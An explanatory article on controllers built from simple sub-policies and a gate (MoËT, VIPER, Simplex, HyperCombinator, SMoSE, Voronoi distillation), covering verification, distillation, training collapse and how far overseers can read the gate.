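# Overseeing AI controllers through simple sub-policies and a gate

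## What does it mean to split a controller into sub-policies and a gate?

A controller is the part of a machine or program that turns what the system observes into what it does next. Thermostats and autopilots both contain one. Engineers now often train controllers instead of writing them, and the result is usually a neural network, a function that can have millions of adjustable numbers and that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Some designers therefore build the controller out of several smaller ones, called sub-policies, and add a gate, which selects the sub-policy that acts at each moment. They hope that people can read the pieces, or prove something about them, even when they can't do so for the whole controller.

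A toy problem shows where the arrangement works best. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019), which describes a method for building controllers out of several decision trees, uses a five-by-five grid with exits past the left and right edges. An agent, the program that moves, starts in a random cell and can go up, down, left or right. It loses 0.1 points for every step until it gets out or has taken 100 steps. Two coordinates, x and y, give its position, counting from zero at the bottom left. The best rule is to go left from every cell below the diagonal and right from every cell above it.

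The gated version of this rule needs one line, 1.06x + 1.11y = 4. For the cell (1, 1), the left-hand side is 2.17, which is less than 4, so the agent goes left. For (3, 3), it is 6.51, which is more than 4, so the agent goes right. The two sub-policies are as simple as possible, since one always outputs "left" and the other always outputs "right". The policy has 3 nodes, one for the decision and two for the outcomes.

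An ordinary decision tree can produce the same behavior, but it needs more nodes. Each of its nodes compares a single coordinate with a number, so it can only cut the grid parallel to the axes and has to build the diagonal as a staircase. This takes 9 nodes on the five-by-five grid and 21 on a ten-by-ten grid, while the gated policy has 3 on both. The two behave identically at every grid size from five to ten. The node count slightly understates the gated policy's complexity, since a node that holds a sloping line contains more than a node that holds "is x below 2?". Nobody needs to study a sub-policy like "always left", so anything wrong with this policy must be in the position of the gate's line.

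### The general form

The cell that the agent occupies is the state: a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to work out what each move would lead to. A move is an action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and "controller" is the engineer's word for the same thing. If s is the state, g the gate and π₁ to πₙ the sub-policies, a gated policy works in two steps:

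k = g(s), then a = πₖ(s).

The gate maps the state to a number k, and sub-policy number k maps the same state to the action a.

That is a hard gate, which lets exactly one sub-policy act. A soft gate gives each sub-policy a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and blends their outputs in those proportions. Blending gives smoother behaviour, but it can produce an action that no sub-policy proposed. For example, if one sub-policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average can go straight into it.

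Many of the policies in this field come from reinforcement learning. A program tries actions and receives a number called the reward after each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The gridworld's penalty of 0.1 points per step is a negative reward that favours short ways out. Designers can train small sub-policies directly this way, or they can train one large network and then fit simple parts to imitate it. MoËT uses the second method, called distillation.

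### Checking the loop

Each action a policy takes changes the state from which it next acts, so a proof about single actions may not show that the whole system is safe. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), which presents a tool for verifying systems controlled by a neural network, separates two problems. The first is whether the network's outputs stay within certain bounds when its inputs do. The second concerns the network together with a model of the thing it steers, and asks whether every state the system can reach from any permitted starting state has the property the engineers want. For example, a car whose steering network is proven never to order a turn sharper than ten degrees may still hit a wall, because that also depends on the car's speed and where the wall is. Ruling out the crash requires a closed-loop check, which follows the system from state to action to next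 state. Even then, the result holds only for the model of the car and the track, which may differ from the real ones.

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) explains that running such a check by following the system forward step by step breaks down over long periods. Verification tools cannot compute the exact set of states the system might be in, so they compute a somewhat larger set, and the excess grows with every step. The alternative is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is always safe, and the proof has to examine only a single step.

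In the gridworld, the cells below the line form an invariant. The action there is always "left", which lowers x and therefore 1.06x + 1.11y, so the next cell is also below the line. An agent that starts below the line never comes under the other sub-policy, so the gate in effect picks only once. Invariants are rarely this easy to find for real machines. Ivanov, Jothimurugan et al. note that finding any invariant can be intractable when the state has many dimensions and the controller is a large network.

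### What an overseer hopes to gain

This is one reason to want smaller parts. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, broke one large invariant proof into smaller ones. In their case studies, verification that had taken hours or timed out then took seconds. They divided the proof, not the controller, so their result is evidence for small proof obligations but not for gates as such. Controllers with more sub-policies can also take longer to verify. Vasic and colleagues used a solver (a program that searches for a counterexample or shows that none exists) to check their policies for balancing a pole on a cart. It took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds for policies with two trees and up to 336 seconds for policies with eight.

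The more intuitive hope is that splitting a controller makes it readable. Vasic and colleagues remark that a person can easily simulate and understand one of their hard-gated models if its trees are small, for instance of depth ten or less, and use few input variables. This remark, made in passing in a paper about verification, is optimistic. A reader can trace one decision through a tree of depth ten in at most ten comparisons, but surveying everything the tree might do can mean checking as many as 1,024 leaves.

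A hard gate with a log of its choices also makes faults easier to trace. If the car swerves, an investigator can find out which sub-policy was acting, then ask whether it was faulty or the gate should have selected another. Engineers can then repair one part and leave the rest alone. This is much harder with a soft gate, because every action combines the outputs of several sub-policies.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that writing on AI governance, including regulation, conflates "oversight" with "control", and they distinguish the two. In their usage, control is operational. People or mechanisms apply it before or while the system runs, to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the fact or belongs to management and policy. It detects failures, remedies them and creates incentives to avoid future ones. On these definitions, a gate that hands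 an aircraft to a backup in mid-flight exercises control, while an engineer who reads the log the next day is doing oversight. An auditor who probes the sub-policies before release is also doing oversight, but the auditor's findings prevent failures only once somebody acts on them through a control.

Manheim and Homewood also hold that oversight is only meaningful if the overseer understands the system. This usually means understanding its inputs and outputs, its components, how the components interact, and how the whole system responds to change. Splitting a controller into simple parts most clearly helps with understanding the components. It is much less clear whether it helps with the interactions, and it may well add some. Manheim and Homewood also argue that when an external mechanism restrains a system's output, evaluators should assess the system and the mechanism together. By that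 standard, a gate is another component that someone has to oversee, not a substitute for an overseer.

### Three designs

Designers have come to gated controllers from different starting points, and their designs differ in who sets the boundaries between sub-policies and which parts are simple.

In a **mixture of experts**, training shapes the sub-policies and the gate together, and nobody sets the boundaries between sub-policies in advance. The design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which trained sets of very simple networks, the experts, to tell vowels apart. Its main change was to the score that training tries to improve. Earlier systems had scored the blend of all the experts' outputs, while *Adaptive Mixtures* scored each expert's own answer and weighted the error by the probability that the gate selects that expert. Suppose the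 right answer is 10 and two experts with equal weights give 4 and 16. The blend is exactly right, so training on the blend has nothing left to correct, even though both experts are wrong. When the experts are scored separately, each misses by 6, the average squared error is 36, and training continues. (The experiments used a logarithmic variant of this score, which worked better.) The difference matters to an overseer because an expert trained on the blend learns to compensate for the other experts' errors, so someone who reads it in isolation will misunderstand it.

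The gate in these systems starts soft and tends to harden during training. Nowlan and Hinton report in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the trained gate nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1. They also found that how the experts divided the work depended heavily on the gate's input. When the gate received only the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it also received the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. MoËT belongs to this family, as does a later system that Wabartha and Pineau describe in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*. They build a policy from a small, adjustable number of linear sub-policies and acknowledge that the gain in readability trades off against performance.

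**In this design, people divide the task into segments and assign a controller to each type of segment.** In the 2021 paper, Ivanov and colleagues divide a simulated racing car's tracks into five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each type gets its own small neural network, with a contract that specifies where the car may be when it enters the segment (the precondition), what it must avoid, and where it must be when it leaves (the postcondition). If the exit region of every segment leads safely into the entry region of any segment that may follow, the car can complete any track built from these segments, including ones nobody has tested.

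The contracts come from program logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare set out in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Each contract is a claim that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds when it finishes. The segments come from hybrid automata, which Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid Automata* (1993) to describe systems that move smoothly within a mode and jump between modes, with separate equations of motion for each mode. The same paper shows that even for very restricted classes of hybrid automata, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system will reach a given state.

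The simulated car has no map. A map would make the gate trivial, because the next segment would be known. Instead, another neural network, the mode predictor, has to work out what kind of segment lies ahead from the 1,081 distances that a laser scanner returns. The gate in this design is thus itself a trained network, and Ivanov and colleagues do not assume that it is right.

**An untrusted controller beside a verified fallback.** Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, called Simplex, in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as an architecture that switches between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs.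 Engineers have proved the slow one correct, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, checks that the result is in order, and times the run. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. Sha points out that the output would be correct whatever replaced the fast program, even a person sorting by hand.

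His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new. The designers added a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. This design requires the least of the complex controller, which can be completely opaque, so it gives an overseer no insight into the controller that flies the aircraft nearly all the time. The secondary controller can keep the system's behaviour above a minimum standard, but only if the switch to it happens soon enough.

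Anyone who oversees one of these systems has to check both whether the sub-policies are sound and whether the right one is acting. A flawless left-turn network can still steer the racing car into the wall if the mode predictor selects it on a right turn, and the 747's control laws may not help a 777 that has already left the range they cover. In the gridworld, moving the line by a few cells would send the agent the wrong way even with both sub-policies unchanged. A gate can also correctly select a sub-policy that has a fault in it.

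## How is a complex controller turned into a few simple sub-policies?

Many of the neural networks that engineers want to split into simple parts are, in a sense, already split. They contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and output zero otherwise. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two ReLUs, and its output is 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1). Below x = 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is 2x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 3 − x. The pattern of units that are on or off determines which of these three linear rules applies. A network with dozens of inputs and thousands of units is likewise a gated policy whose sub-policies are all linear, meaning that each one multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant.

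This doesn't make the network readable, because there are far too many rules. Wabartha and Pineau point out that a network with a single input and two layers of 64 units can contain more than 4,000 of them. Their trained controller, which made a simulated cheetah run, used about 950 different linear rules in an episode of 1,000 steps. (They call this network small in the main text, but according to their appendix it has two layers of 1,024 units.) Hardly any rules recurred from stride to stride, even though running is repetitive.

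Smaller networks use fewer rules but perform worse. Networks that used fewer than 100 rules per episode barely scored above 600 on the cheetah task, while larger ones reached about 800. Networks with four units used four to ten rules and scored around 400. Wabartha and Pineau also tried penalising large weights during training, hoping that a sparser network would use fewer rules. With a mild penalty, the large network still used more than 900 rules. With a stronger penalty, it used a single rule and scored below 1.

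Designers therefore separate the gate from the sub-policies and control the number of sub-policies directly, whether they distil a trained network or train the gated policy from the start.

### Distilling a trained network

A direct way to distil a network is to record its actions in many states and fit a simple policy to them. Wabartha and Pineau tried this on the cheetah. They computed the actions of a trained network, the teacher, in a million states and trained a 32-unit network, the student, to reproduce them. The student's average error fell during training, but no version of it learned to run. They suspect that such a small student had to make some errors, and that some of these came at key moments.

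Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) explain in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* that a student's small errors can also compound. After a small error, the student is in a slightly different state from the one the teacher would have reached. The record contains fewer examples of such states, so the next error is likely to be larger. The resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of the task.

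VIPER, a method Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, addresses both problems. Its student is a single decision tree. As Vasic and colleagues describe it, the teacher controls the system in the first round, while a program records each state and the teacher's action in it, then fits a tree to these examples. In the second round, the tree controls the system and reaches states that the teacher would have avoided. The program adds these states to the collection, along with the actions the teacher would have taken, and fits a new tree for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that earned the most reward.

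The program also gives some examples priority. It uses the teacher's Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. The importance of a state is the difference between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose a car on a wide, empty road can expect 100 points if it steers slightly left and 99 if it steers slightly right. The importance of this state is the difference, 1. If the car is at the edge of a cliff and can expect 100 points one way and 0 the other, the importance is 100, and the program is more likely to pick this state when it assembles the training set for the next tree. A small tree can't match the teacher everywhere, so it helps to shift its mistakes to states where they lose few points. Vasic and colleagues credit this weighting with faster learning and shallower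 trees.

Letting the student collect its own states does not always help. Wabartha and Pineau also tried this with their 32-unit student, though without VIPER's weighting, and it did no better. VIPER's trees can also get large. Vasic and colleagues raised the depth limit until the reward stopped improving, which happened at depth 8 for balancing a pole on a cart, 20 for landing a simulated spacecraft and 30 for the video game Pong.

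MoËT keeps VIPER's loop but fits several trees and a gate in each round instead of one tree. Because the gate can draw sloping boundaries, the trees no longer have to build staircases, as the single tree did in the gridworld. The gate computes a linear score for each tree and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

gⱼ(x) = exp(θⱼ·x) / Σₖ exp(θₖ·x).

Here x is the state, θⱼ is the list of numbers the gate has learned for tree j, and θⱼ·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by those numbers.

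A gate like this can learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number a little in whatever direction reduces the error. A tree can't, because its yes-or-no questions don't change gradually. MoËT therefore alternates between the trees and the gate. It first works out how far each tree is responsible for each example:

hⱼ = gⱼ(x) pⱼ / Σₖ gₖ(x) pₖ,

where pⱼ is the probability that tree j gives to the teacher's action. Suppose the gate gives two trees equal weight, the teacher goes left, and the trees give "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The first tree's responsibility is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the second's is 0.25. The program then grows new trees, counting this as three quarters of an example for the first and a quarter of an example for the second. After that it moves the gate's weights one step towards the responsibilities and starts again. A tree with a slight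 advantage in some part of the state space gets a larger share of the examples from there and improves on them, so the trees gradually specialise.

After training, the designer can make the gate hard by using only the tree with the highest weight. Vasic and colleagues state that this does not hurt performance, but in one of their five tasks, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the soft versions did better than the hard ones.

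VIPER and MoËT both reached the maximum score in the pole task and in Pong. In the pole task, MoËT's best students chose the teacher's action more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for VIPER's, which is about six disagreements in an episode of the maximum 200 steps. Rewards differed more clearly in the spacecraft task, where the best hard-gated MoËT policy scored over 260, the best VIPER tree around 215, and the teacher 191. Luck probably inflates the students' figures because they come from the best of many trained policies. When Vasic and colleagues ran the selected policies again, most of the leaders stayed ahead, but not all.

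MoËT's best policy for the pole consists of two trees of depth zero, one that always pushes the cart left and one that always pushes it right. The gate selects "right" if

2.18p + 7.22v + 20.64α + 25.33ω > −1,

where p and v are the cart's position and velocity, and α and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. As in the gridworld, the sub-policies are trivial and the gate does all the work. Distillation has produced a very short policy in this case, but it has done so by moving the whole problem into the gate.

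### Adding sub-policies where the critic gives a low score

In MoËT, the designer sets the number of trees in advance. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, start with one sub-policy and add more as the need arises. They rely on the critic, a second neural network that many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate Q(s, a). The method works in rounds:

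1. A program records the original policy's states and actions over 100 episodes and fits one linear sub-policy to all of them. The first recorded state serves as this sub-policy's prototype.
2. It picks out the states that lie more than a set distance from the prototype and uses the critic to score the action that the sub-policy would take in each.
3. It keeps the half or more of these states with the lowest scores, groups them into clusters, and makes the centre of each cluster the prototype of a new linear sub-policy.
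4. It assigns every recorded state to the nearest prototype, retrains each sub-policy on its own states, and returns to step 2, now going through every region in turn.

The resulting gate is hard. It selects the sub-policy i whose prototype cᵢ minimizes the distance ‖s − cᵢ‖. The regions form a Voronoi diagram, which gives the method its name.

The critic's score is an imperfect guide to where a new sub-policy would help, because the method ranks states by the score for the sub-policy's action without subtracting the score for the original policy's action. For example, a lander may be about to crash whatever it does. If the original action is worth −90 there and the sub-policy's is worth −91, the state ranks among the worst, even though a better sub-policy could gain only one point. In another state, the original action might be worth 100 and the sub-policy's 40. The sub-policy loses 60 points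 there, but the method may pass over the state because 40 is a comparatively good score.

Deproost and colleagues tested whether the critic helps by comparing their method with a version that places new prototypes at random. They ran each version 20 times on four tasks. The table gives the average scores and the average number of regions, each of which has its own linear sub-policy.

| Task | Original network | Critic-driven | Regions | Random | Regions |
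|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

In the first three tasks, the critic-driven policy keeps between 89% and 97% of the original score. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to walk, it keeps only 72%. Deproost and colleagues write that random placement does slightly better everywhere except in BipedalWalker, but in their table the critic-driven version is also just ahead in SimpleGoal. The gaps in the first three tasks are small. The critic's main benefit is that its policies need only about a third to a little over half as many regions as those with random placement. But their scores vary more from run to run in all four tasks, and in LunarLander the standard deviation is 25 points,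 about twice that of the random version.

The sub-policies are easy to follow on small problems such as MountainCar, where an underpowered car can climb the hill on its right only by first rolling back up the slope on its left. One run of the method produced three sub-policies. In the middle region, where the car starts, the force on it is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is its position and v its velocity. When the car is at rest at x = −0.573, the force is about −0.5, which pushes it left. When it returns to that point with a velocity of 0.03, the velocity term adds 1.2, so the force becomes about 0.7 and pushes it right. On the final climb, the third sub-policy pushes right at full strength.

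BipedalWalker's state has 24 variables, so its 117 linear sub-policies contain about 2,800 weights for each motor. Each sub-policy is as simple in form as those for the car, but few people would want to read all 117.

### Training the gated policy from the start

Akrour and colleagues also object to distillation because a simple policy may have to solve a task differently from a network, for instance by crawling where the network runs, and imitating the network is then the wrong goal. A simple policy that learns directly from rewards can find whatever strategy suits it. The drop in BipedalWalker fits this argument, but MoËT's student outscored its teacher in the spacecraft task, so imitation doesn't always hold a student back. None of these authors trained the same gated policy on the same task by both distillation and learning from rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the lost performance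 is due to distillation itself.

Akrour and colleagues use the simplest sub-policies of all. Each consists of a prototype state sᵢ and a single fixed action aᵢ, such as a particular set of forces on a robot's joints. The gate is soft and depends on distance. Each sub-policy has a raw weight

wᵢ(s) = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²),

which falls as the current state s moves away from the prototype. The number τ is fixed and controls how fast the weight falls, and training adjusts the multiplier cᵢ. The policy's action is then

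a = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) aᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ(s)),

plus some random variation during training so that the robot tries new things. If two sub-policies have raw weights of 3 and 1, the action is three fifths of a₁ plus one fifth of a₂. The remaining fifth goes to a default action of zero, which accounts for the 1 in the denominator. When the robot is far from every prototype, the default takes over almost completely, and anyone who monitors the weights can tell that the policy has reached unfamiliar territory.

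Each prototype has to be a state that the robot has actually been in. This makes training harder, because gradient descent can't pick items from a list. The algorithm therefore alternates between adjusting the actions and multipliers by gradient descent and trying out recently visited states in place of some prototypes. It prefers sets in which each visited state is close to one prototype and not to several. Akrour and colleagues also let two standard reinforcement learning algorithms move the prototypes freely, and for each of four simulated robots at least one of the two scored higher than their own method. But some of the resulting prototypes were postures in which parts of the robot collided with each other, and nobody could relate the individual actions to the way the robot moved.

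With the restriction in place, a four-legged robot learned to walk using 10 prototypes and 378 adjustable numbers, compared with 6,544 for the usual network. A two-legged walker learned only to stand, even with 40 prototypes. Across seven tasks, the method with its largest number of prototypes beat PPO on five and TRPO on two, both standard algorithms for training networks. With the small numbers of prototypes that Akrour and colleagues recommend for readability, it lost to both algorithms on all seven tasks.

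The trained robots often relied on only some of their sub-policies. A one-legged hopper used mainly three of its ten, for pushing off, turning the ankle and landing. But when Akrour and colleagues gave the hopper only three from the beginning, at best it learned not to fall over. The extra sub-policies seem to help during training even if the finished policy hardly needs them, so designers may do better to start with too many and remove some afterwards.

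The HyperCombinator, the system that Wabartha and Pineau built, has linear sub-policies instead of fixed actions, and a hard gate:

k = g(x), then a = tanh(θₖ·x + b).

Sub-policy k multiplies the inputs x by its weights θₖ, and all the sub-policies share the same constant b. The function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 that the motors accept. The gate outputs a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 in the position of the selected sub-policy and zeros everywhere else. Computing this list is less simple, because the gate for the robot tasks is a neural network with three layers of 1,024 units.

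Hard gates are difficult to train because a slight change to the gate's parameters usually leaves its choice the same, which gives gradient descent no information about how to improve the gate. Wabartha and Pineau address this with the straight-through estimator. The policy acts on the hard choice, but the training algorithm treats that choice as a soft blend when it computes how to change the gate. The algorithm also adds random noise to the gate's scores during these updates so that the gate sometimes selects other sub-policies. The policy acts without this noise, so the same state always leads to the same sub-policy.

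*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) makes the gate linear too. Its policy has M experts, usually eight. The gate, called a router, gives each expert m a score Θₘ·s, where s is the state and Θₘ is a list of learned weights. The router selects the expert with the highest score, and that expert outputs the action θₘ·s, where θₘ is its own list of weights. During training, the scores go through a softmax before the router picks the highest. Because softmax values add up to 1, each depends on every score, so a single update can adjust all the experts' scores, not just the winner's. For a two-legged walker, the whole policy has 1,872 adjustable numbers, of which 360 are active in any one step, compared with 73,484 in the standard network for the task.

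### Why one sub-policy tends to take over

A typical failure when training a gate together with its sub-policies is that the gate can end up selecting the same one in every state, which leaves the designer with a single linear policy. At the start, all the sub-policies are about equally bad, but one happens to do slightly better, so the gate selects it more often. With a hard gate, only the selected sub-policy acts, so it also gets most of the training, which increases its lead.

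Wabartha and Pineau warn that the HyperCombinator can collapse in this way. They also ran a method by Qiu and Zhu, which learns a tree with linear controllers at its leaves, on the cheetah task, and it ended up as a single linear policy. To prevent collapse in their own system, they discourage the gate from producing extreme scores, and they add a bonus for variety to the quantity that training tries to increase. The bonus is the entropy of the gate's average choice over a batch of B states:

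H( (1/B) Σᵢ g(xᵢ) ),

where g(xᵢ) is the one-hot list for state xᵢ. Entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. If the gate sends the whole batch to one of eight sub-policies, the shares are one 1 and seven 0s, and the entropy is 0. If it sends an eighth of the batch to each, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08, which is the maximum. Because the formula averages the choices first, the gate can be completely decisive about every single state and still earn the full bonus, as long as it makes different choices in different states.

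Vincze and colleagues use two penalties instead, which they take from earlier work on large image-recognition networks. The first adds up each expert's softmax weights over a batch of states and calls the total the expert's importance. The penalty is

½ · (standard deviation of the importances / mean of the importances)².

With four experts and 100 states, the penalty is 0 if each expert has an importance of 25. If one expert has an importance of 100 and the others have 0, the mean is still 25, but the standard deviation is about 43.3 and the penalty is 1.5.

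Importance alone can miss a collapse. If the router gives one expert a weight of 0.28 in every state and the other three 0.24 each, the importances are 28, 24, 24 and 24, and the penalty is close to zero. Yet the first expert has the highest weight every time and would do all the work. The second penalty has the same form but replaces importance with load, which is based on the probability that each expert would win if the router's scores contained some random noise. (The printed formulas for both penalties have the experts' actions where the router's scores should apparently be.)

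These penalties push the gate to use all the experts about equally, whether or not the task calls for it. The hopper that Akrour and colleagues trained relied mainly on three sub-policies, which a penalty for uneven use would have discouraged. So a policy that makes heavy use of eight experts doesn't show that the task has eight parts, since some of the boundaries between experts may exist only because of the penalty.

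### What the simplicity costs

Wabartha and Pineau tested the HyperCombinator on 23 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. They report the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) on a scale from 0 to 1. The HyperCombinator scored 0.81 with 8 sub-policies and 0.85 with 64, while an ordinary network trained with the same algorithm (SAC) scored 0.87. The uncertainty ranges of the last two scores overlap. With 8 sub-policies, the HyperCombinator beat the network or came within 3% of it in 57% of the tasks.

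This is a small loss for a policy that can respond in only eight ways, but two things make it look smaller than it is. First, those scores come from training runs of one million steps. Wabartha and Pineau continued to five million in four tasks. The HyperCombinator was ahead early in the cheetah task and for a while in all three humanoid robot tasks, perhaps because each sub-policy is trained in many states, but the network it replaces later caught up or overtook it. Second, the gate has one more layer than that network, so some of the performance that the simple sub-policies seem to preserve may come from the gate.

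More sub-policies help up to a point. In a walking task, the score rose as Wabartha and Pineau increased the number of sub-policies from 4 to 128, then fell at 256, possibly because the gate has trouble learning to coordinate so many. In mazes, where a four-legged robot must navigate as well as walk, all versions of the HyperCombinator needed more training than the network and failed more often.

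SMoSE has no large network in its gate, and it generally loses more performance. Vincze and colleagues compared it with two SAC-trained networks, one with about as many parameters as SMoSE and the other the much larger standard network. The scores are averages over ten trained policies with 100 episodes each, and higher is better.

| Task | SMoSE, 8 experts | Network of similar size | Large network |
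|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,020 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 |

SMoSE nearly matches the large network in Walker2d and slightly outscores it in Hopper, but it reaches only 62% of the large network's score in HalfCheetah. The middle column helps explain why. In HalfCheetah, the small network scores about 2,800 points lower than the large one, and a gated linear policy of the same size as the small network scores another 1,700 lower. Using 32 experts instead of 8 raises SMoSE's score to 7,970, which closes only about 15% of the gap to the large network.

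SMoSE fails in Swimmer, where a chain of three links has to propel itself through a fluid. It scores between 44 and 47 with anywhere from 3 to 32 experts. SAC may be partly to blame, since the networks that Vincze and colleagues trained with it also do badly. A network trained with PPO scores 93, and two methods that evolve small programs score about 280.

Vincze and colleagues also claim that SMoSE outperforms earlier interpretable methods in every task except Swimmer. The evidence for this is weaker, because they read those methods' scores off plots in other papers instead of running the methods themselves. The methods are CGP and LGP, which evolve programs, and a 40-prototype policy that Akrour and colleagues trained, listed as "Metric-40". The Metric-40 scores for HalfCheetah and Ant are identical down to the decimals, so one of them is probably a copying error. Akrour and colleagues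 also used a different simulator, PyBullet, whose robots are heavier and, by their account, generally harder to control than those in MuJoCo, which Vincze and colleagues used. The comparison with Metric-40 is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

The linear and prototype-based policies in these experiments receive positions, angles, velocities and similar quantities as inputs. These inputs are much of the reason the sub-policies are simple, because people can interpret a weight on a knee angle more easily than a weight on one pixel of a camera image. Prototypes might work better than weights for images, since people can recognise a situation from a picture. But the gate would need a different measure of distance. Two photographs of the same road can differ in nearly every pixel if the camera moves slightly, so the straight-line distance between them is a poor guide to whether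 they call for the same action. Akrour and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Deproost and colleagues mention that Kohler and colleagues get around it for Atari video games by first extracting features from the screen, then distilling policies into decision trees that use those features. The trees then have inputs that people can understand, but anyone checking such a policy must also check that the extracted features are right.

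## Can an overseer read the gate as well as the sub-policies?

Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that a policy made of linear pieces should ideally have to be interpretable, and they check their own system, the HyperCombinator, against the list.

| Property | What it requires | HyperCombinator |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy transparency | The step from inputs to the sub-policy's action is easy to understand | Yes |
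| Assignation transparency | The step from inputs to the choice of sub-policy is easy to understand | No |
| Separation | A single sub-policy acts at each step, during training and afterwards | Yes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | People can compare the acting sub-policy with the others | Yes |
| Generalisation | Sub-policies carry over to similar inputs | Yes, since each has to serve in many states |
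| Causality | People can justify each input's causal influence on success in the task | No |

The sub-policies are easy to read in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. Each of the eight sub-policies computes the force on the cart from five weighted inputs, plus a constant that all eight share, so 41 numbers describe them all. The one that does most of the balancing has a negative weight on the cart's velocity, so it pushes the cart left when the cart drifts right. Two others have almost the same weights, so the policy has about seven distinct ways of responding.

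The gate has three layers of 1,024 units and about 2.1 million weights, which is why Wabartha and Pineau call their approach "interpretable conditioned on the choice of a sub-policy". If the log shows that sub-policy 3 pushed the cart left, an overseer can work out how much each input contributed to the push and what the other seven sub-policies would have done in the same state. But the overseer can't work out why the gate selected sub-policy 3, how far the pole would have had to tilt for the gate to select another, or what the gate would select in an untried state.

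The HyperCombinator lacks a causal account for the same reason. An input can have a weight of zero in the acting sub-policy and still determine which sub-policy acts. In the gridworld, the agent's position alone determines whether "always left" acts. Because position doesn't change what "always left" does, someone who read only the sub-policies would conclude that position doesn't matter.

The log of the gate's choices makes up for some of this. In the cheetah task, the HyperCombinator cycles repeatedly through its sub-policies, as one would expect of a running animal. In one maze, a four-legged robot alternated between sub-policies 0 and 1 to walk straight and between 2 and 3 to turn. It began with 2 and 3, and a video showed that it had started facing the wrong way. But a label like "turning" only describes what a sub-policy did in the runs somebody watched, and the gate could use the same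 sub-policy for something else in another maze.

### Gates that people are meant to read

Deproost and colleagues criticise an earlier system by Akrour and colleagues on these grounds, writing that its neural gate over linear sub-policies leaves the whole with "only modest explainability". Their own gate goes by the nearest prototype and SMoSE's router by the highest linear score, but these rules are more alike than they look. The squared distance from a state s to a prototype c is

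‖s − c‖² = ‖s‖² − 2c·s + ‖c‖².

The term ‖s‖² is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one that maximizes c·s − ½‖c‖², a linear score plus a constant. Both gates therefore divide the state space with flat boundaries. The advantage of prototypes is that their weights describe a situation people can picture, such as a car at rest in a valley.

An overseer can easily read the gate for MountainCar and could sketch it in a minute. Its three prototypes have positions of −0.880, −0.573 and −0.175 and velocities of 0.002, 0 and 0.044. The velocities differ so little that the gate switches between sub-policies almost entirely on position, at about −0.73 and −0.37.

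The sketch depends on the units, however. If the designers had kept the same prototypes but recorded velocity in units a hundred times smaller, the velocity numbers would be a hundred times larger and would dominate the distance. Under the published gate, a car at −0.2 with a velocity of 0.01 gets the full-strength push to the right. After the change of units, a car in the same physical state would get the leftmost sub-policy, which would push it left. An auditor of a nearest-prototype gate should therefore ask how the designers scaled each variable.

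The gate is much harder to read when there are more variables. For BipedalWalker, Deproost and colleagues plotted the prototypes by the robot's horizontal and vertical speed and found clusters, but had difficulty explaining them because 22 other variables could be responsible. They concede that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight, and leave describing them to future work.

### Reading the experts of a robot arm

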